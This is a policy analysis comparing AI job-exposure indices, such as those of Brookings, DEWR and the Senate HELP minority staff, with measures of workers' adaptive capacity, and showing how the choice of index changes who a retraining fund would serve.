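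*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, Brookings, 2026) compares workers' capacity to adapt with their exposure to AI. Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter of exposure, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter of capacity. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

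Exposure and capacity correlate at 0.50, mainly because workers in exposed occupations have more savings. The group of 6.1 million is less stable than that correlation. It consists of ten occupations, and general office clerks make up two-fifths of it. The table shows how close some occupations are to the cutoffs of 46% for exposure and 25 for capacity. The last column gives the combined score that Manning and Aguirre use to shade a chart, which is the square root of exposure times the shortfall in capacity.

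| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity | Workers | In the 6.1 million | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 | No | 0.76 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million | Yes | 0.71 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 | No | 0.64 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million | Yes | 0.62 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 | No | 0.00 |

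Receptionists have a higher combined score than office clerks but fall outside the group with high exposure and low capacity. Raising the capacity limit to include them and the other occupations that score 29 or 30 would increase the group's total to 7.4 million workers. In another version of the study, which used 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre found only 3.3 million workers with high exposure and low capacity.

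The exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* and give half credit to tasks that need additional software. Manning and Aguirre's many checks change the capacity score but keep the same exposure scores. In these checks, the correlation between the two scores stayed positive, and the vulnerable workers were still mostly clerical. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) replicates the study with public data in place of commercial data and finds a similar correlation of 0.47.

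A different exposure index could change the result much more. The language-model version of the AIOE puts secretaries and office clerks about one standard deviation above average, so most of the group would probably still count as highly exposed. Webb's patent scores put office support below average, so most of the 6.1 million would no longer count as highly exposed, and the figure of 86% women would no longer apply. Robot exposure is highest in low-paid work, where people tend to have little saved, so a robot index might even reverse the correlation between exposure and capacity.

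The capacity score also has weaknesses. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers …”*, Papanikolaou (2025) commented on an earlier draft that housing is the main form of saving for many households, so leaving it out may understate their resources. He also noted that young workers have more to lose because more of their lifetime earnings are ahead of them. Studies also conflict on whether educated workers cope better with displacement. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Braga in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages and high-school dropouts lost 3%, but they also cite a Swedish study that found smaller losses among more educated workers.

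Skill transferability is a less reliable measure if AI affects many similar jobs at once. The index averages the similarity between an occupation and all others, giving more weight to large and growing ones. Suppose half of the jobs open to a secretary are clerical, with a similarity of 0.9, and the other half have a similarity of 0.6. The average is 0.75. If AI removes half of the clerical jobs, the average falls only to 0.70, although half of the best matches have disappeared. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index works best when a job loss is isolated and related occupations stay stable.

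### Australia's automation scores

Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, scores each occupation separately for automation and augmentation. In *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), it concluded that generative AI would generally augment work more than automate it, and that routine clerical and administrative jobs had the greatest potential for automation. The agency followed the ILO's method of having a language model judge the tasks.

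*Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed* (The Conversation, 2026) analyses automation scores and finds that 15 of the 20 most exposed occupations are female-dominated. Four are balanced, and the only male-dominated one is financial dealers. Of the 20 least exposed occupations, 17 are male-dominated. The article argues that policymakers who think of women's work as mainly care may wrongly assume that AI will not affect it, and will miss the pattern unless they look for it.

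These are counts of occupations, not workers, so they exaggerate how much exposure differs between employed women and men. *AI and employment in Australia* (2026), from Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), reports that women make up 56% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 48% of all workers. An employed woman is therefore about 1.4 times as likely as an employed man to work in that fifth. Women's share varies widely within this group, whose largest occupations include general clerks (84% women) and software programmers (17% women), according to Women's Agenda's *AI could unwind our women’s workforce participation rate*.

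The Australian Services Union also warns that AI will affect women heavily. According to *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026), the union bases this warning on its largely female membership and a survey rather than on the agency's scores. In the survey, 43% of workers thought AI could make their job redundant within ten years, and only 32.5% of workplaces offered AI training. The union wants government and employers to fund a national training programme. The survey supports the claim that training is scarce, but workers' fears don't show how many jobs AI will replace.

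The choice of index affects which Australians appear most exposed. The University of Sydney's *The wired belt where AI could reshape Australian politics* combines three exposure measures for the country's 150 federal electorates. It covers augmentation and task redesign as well as automation, and it points to educated, professional communities in the big cities. A politician who read only this study might worry about lawyers and consultants rather than the payroll clerks who might cause concern if automation scores were the only guide.

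DEWR tested whether the automation scores predict employment. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Its model compares growth before and after ChatGPT's release. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 0.14% loss of employment per quarter relative to the earlier trend, or about 2% over 13 quarters. The 95% confidence interval for the 13-quarter loss is roughly 0.3% to 3.4%.

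The estimate is statistically significant only with the agency's own scores. With the AIOE it is smaller and not significant (p = 0.25), and with Anthropic's observed exposure it is close to zero (p = 0.95). DEWR calls this the main reason for caution. But the samples also differ, because about a quarter of the 355 occupations have no match in each of the American indices and drop out of those tests.

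The evidence from vacancies is similarly mixed. The Conversation reports that openings for bookkeepers and personal assistants were about 22% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, compared with a fall of 1.7% in all vacancies. But when DEWR ran its model on job advertisements across all occupations, it found no significant worsening for exposed jobs after ChatGPT's release, and advertisements for those jobs had already been growing more slowly.

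DEWR concluded that its findings justified further monitoring, but not the claim that AI had reduced employment. A DEWR ministerial press release stressed the lack of large-scale job losses, while The Daily Aus focused on who was exposed in its headline, *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation*. The headline is misleading about graduates, who make up 44% of workers in the most exposed fifth, above the national figure of 39%, but 58% in the middle fifth, which includes teachers, nurses and solicitors.

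### From task scores to 97 million jobs

Some political documents go much further than DEWR. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by the Democratic minority staff of the US Senate's health, education and labour (HELP) committee, estimates that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, and describes the method used.

The staff used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate 15,638 O\*NET tasks in 774 occupations on a four-level scale, from "could not be automated" to "could be fully automated" in the next ten years. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, with double weight for core tasks, and converted the average into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied this percentage by the number of people employed in the occupation and added up the results.

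The task ratings cannot support the conversion because they contain no information about costs, demand for the product or what workers would do with the time saved. If the staff had assumed that employers would cut half as many jobs for the same ratings, the total would have been about 49 million. The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describe their figure as one potential future, but the subtitle says that AI and automation "could destroy nearly 100 million" jobs.

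The ranking of occupations depends on which technologies are included. The instructions covered automated machines as well as language models, so fast-food workers rank first, with 89% of jobs replaced, followed by customer service representatives and by labourers who move freight and stock. The staff's list is closer to Frey and Osborne's than to any index of generative AI, so readers who take it as a forecast about chatbots will expect job losses in the wrong occupations.

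Most of the staff's proposals depend little on which workers rank as most exposed. A 32-hour week without loss of pay, or seats for workers on company boards, would apply to drivers and accountants alike. The proposed robot tax depends more on the ranking, because its revenue would go to workers harmed by AI, and someone would have to decide which workers qualify.

### One retraining fund, four groups of workers

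Suppose a government sets up a fund to retrain workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs. Published figures do not allow an exact fifth for every index, so the table uses the nearest available group. Women hold about 48% of US jobs.

| Basis for the fund | Workers served first | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Robot index (Sartor and colleagues) | Builders, drivers and machine operators | 3% to 29%, depending on the job family |
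| Patent index (Webb) | Farm workers, programmers, engineers and machine operators | 16% to 29%, depending on the job family |
| Task ratings (Eloundou and colleagues) | Professionals and office staff | About 57% |
| Task ratings and adaptive capacity (Manning and Aguirre) | Secretaries, office clerks and licence clerks | 86% |

The estimate that women make up 57% of highly exposed workers comes from Brookings' 2024 finding that 36% of women and 25% of men work in occupations with exposure scores of at least 0.5. Those occupations employ about 30% of workers, so women's share of the most exposed fifth could differ.

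A fund for affected workers would give lorry drivers high priority if it used the robot index, but almost nothing if it used the task ratings. Giving them so little is reasonable if the fund is for people affected by language models, but a serious omission if self-driving lorries spread first. A fund that used the patent index would put programmers and farm workers in the same programme, although they need different courses and only the programmers are likely to have substantial savings.

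Accounting for adaptive capacity changes who would receive aid more than it changes how many workers count as exposed. A $10 billion fund split equally among the 37.1 million highly exposed workers would pay each about $270. About $7.1 billion would go to workers in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and $1.6 billion to the 6.1 million workers with the least. Restricting the fund to those 6.1 million would raise the payment to about $1,640 each.

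Targeting by place would work much less well, because workers with high exposure and low capacity are a small minority in every area. They make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment across US metropolitan and smaller urban areas. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

The capacity-based fund would also miss the workers with the clearest recent losses. The index rates software developers as adaptable, even though employment has fallen sharply among the youngest. It gives the whole occupation one score and counts a young workforce as an advantage.

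Need is also different from the benefit of training. Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) quotes a study of displaced workers in which training raised earnings by only a quarter less for AI-exposed workers than for less exposed ones. But exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training, which favours general courses over teaching every secretary to work with AI. The gains came mostly in years when employers were short of staff, so a training fund might achieve less in a recession.

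### Acting now, publishing ranges or waiting for losses

Jobs and Skills Australia argues for acting before the effects are clear, because delays in training policy can add to the uncertainty and waste opportunities. Late help can also harm workers. Manning and colleagues cite research on the Great Recession in which displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. Clerical work also scores high in most indices of generative AI exposure, so the case for supporting clerks does not depend on a single rater.

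But exposure can be a poor guide to which jobs people should leave. Software programmers are in Australia's most exposed fifth, yet their employment has grown by 25% since November 2022. A fund that had moved them into other work in 2022 would have taken them out of a fast-growing occupation. Acting early is easier to justify for general training, which keeps its value if the index is wrong, than for steering people away from particular jobs.

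Publishing results from several indices would at least reveal such doubts. The slower growth that DEWR found with the Australian scores was already in some doubt because it lost statistical significance when DEWR left out the COVID-19 period or counted hours instead of workers. The tests with the AIOE and Anthropic's index gave a stronger reason for caution. But a range of results is harder to turn into a rule about who qualifies for help than a single result. DEWR lists the five most exposed occupations under each of the Australian scores, the AIOE and Anthropic's index. If a fund accepted occupations on at least one list, 13 would qualify. If it required at least two, only keyboard operators and call centre workers would qualify. No occupation is on all three lists. The choice between these rules depends on whether the government would rather pay for people who turn out not to need help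 or miss people who do.

Equitable Growth wants policymakers to have measures of AI's impact that go beyond estimates, partly because a rating model's biases affect its scores. Basing funding on measured job losses would avoid that problem and keep money from going to occupations that AI doesn't affect. However, employment figures don't show why jobs were lost, so researchers usually still need exposure or usage scores to link the losses to AI, as in the studies reviewed in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. The figures can also arrive late. A change in Australia's labour force survey prevented DEWR from updating its analysis until late 2026.

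Some policies can help workers without relying on an exposure index. In *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026), Manning told Route Fifty that governments could make unemployment insurance more generous and longer lasting. This insurance pays people who have lost a job, whatever their occupation's exposure score and whether or not AI was the cause. It does little for graduates who cannot find work, because they usually have no previous job on which to base a claim.
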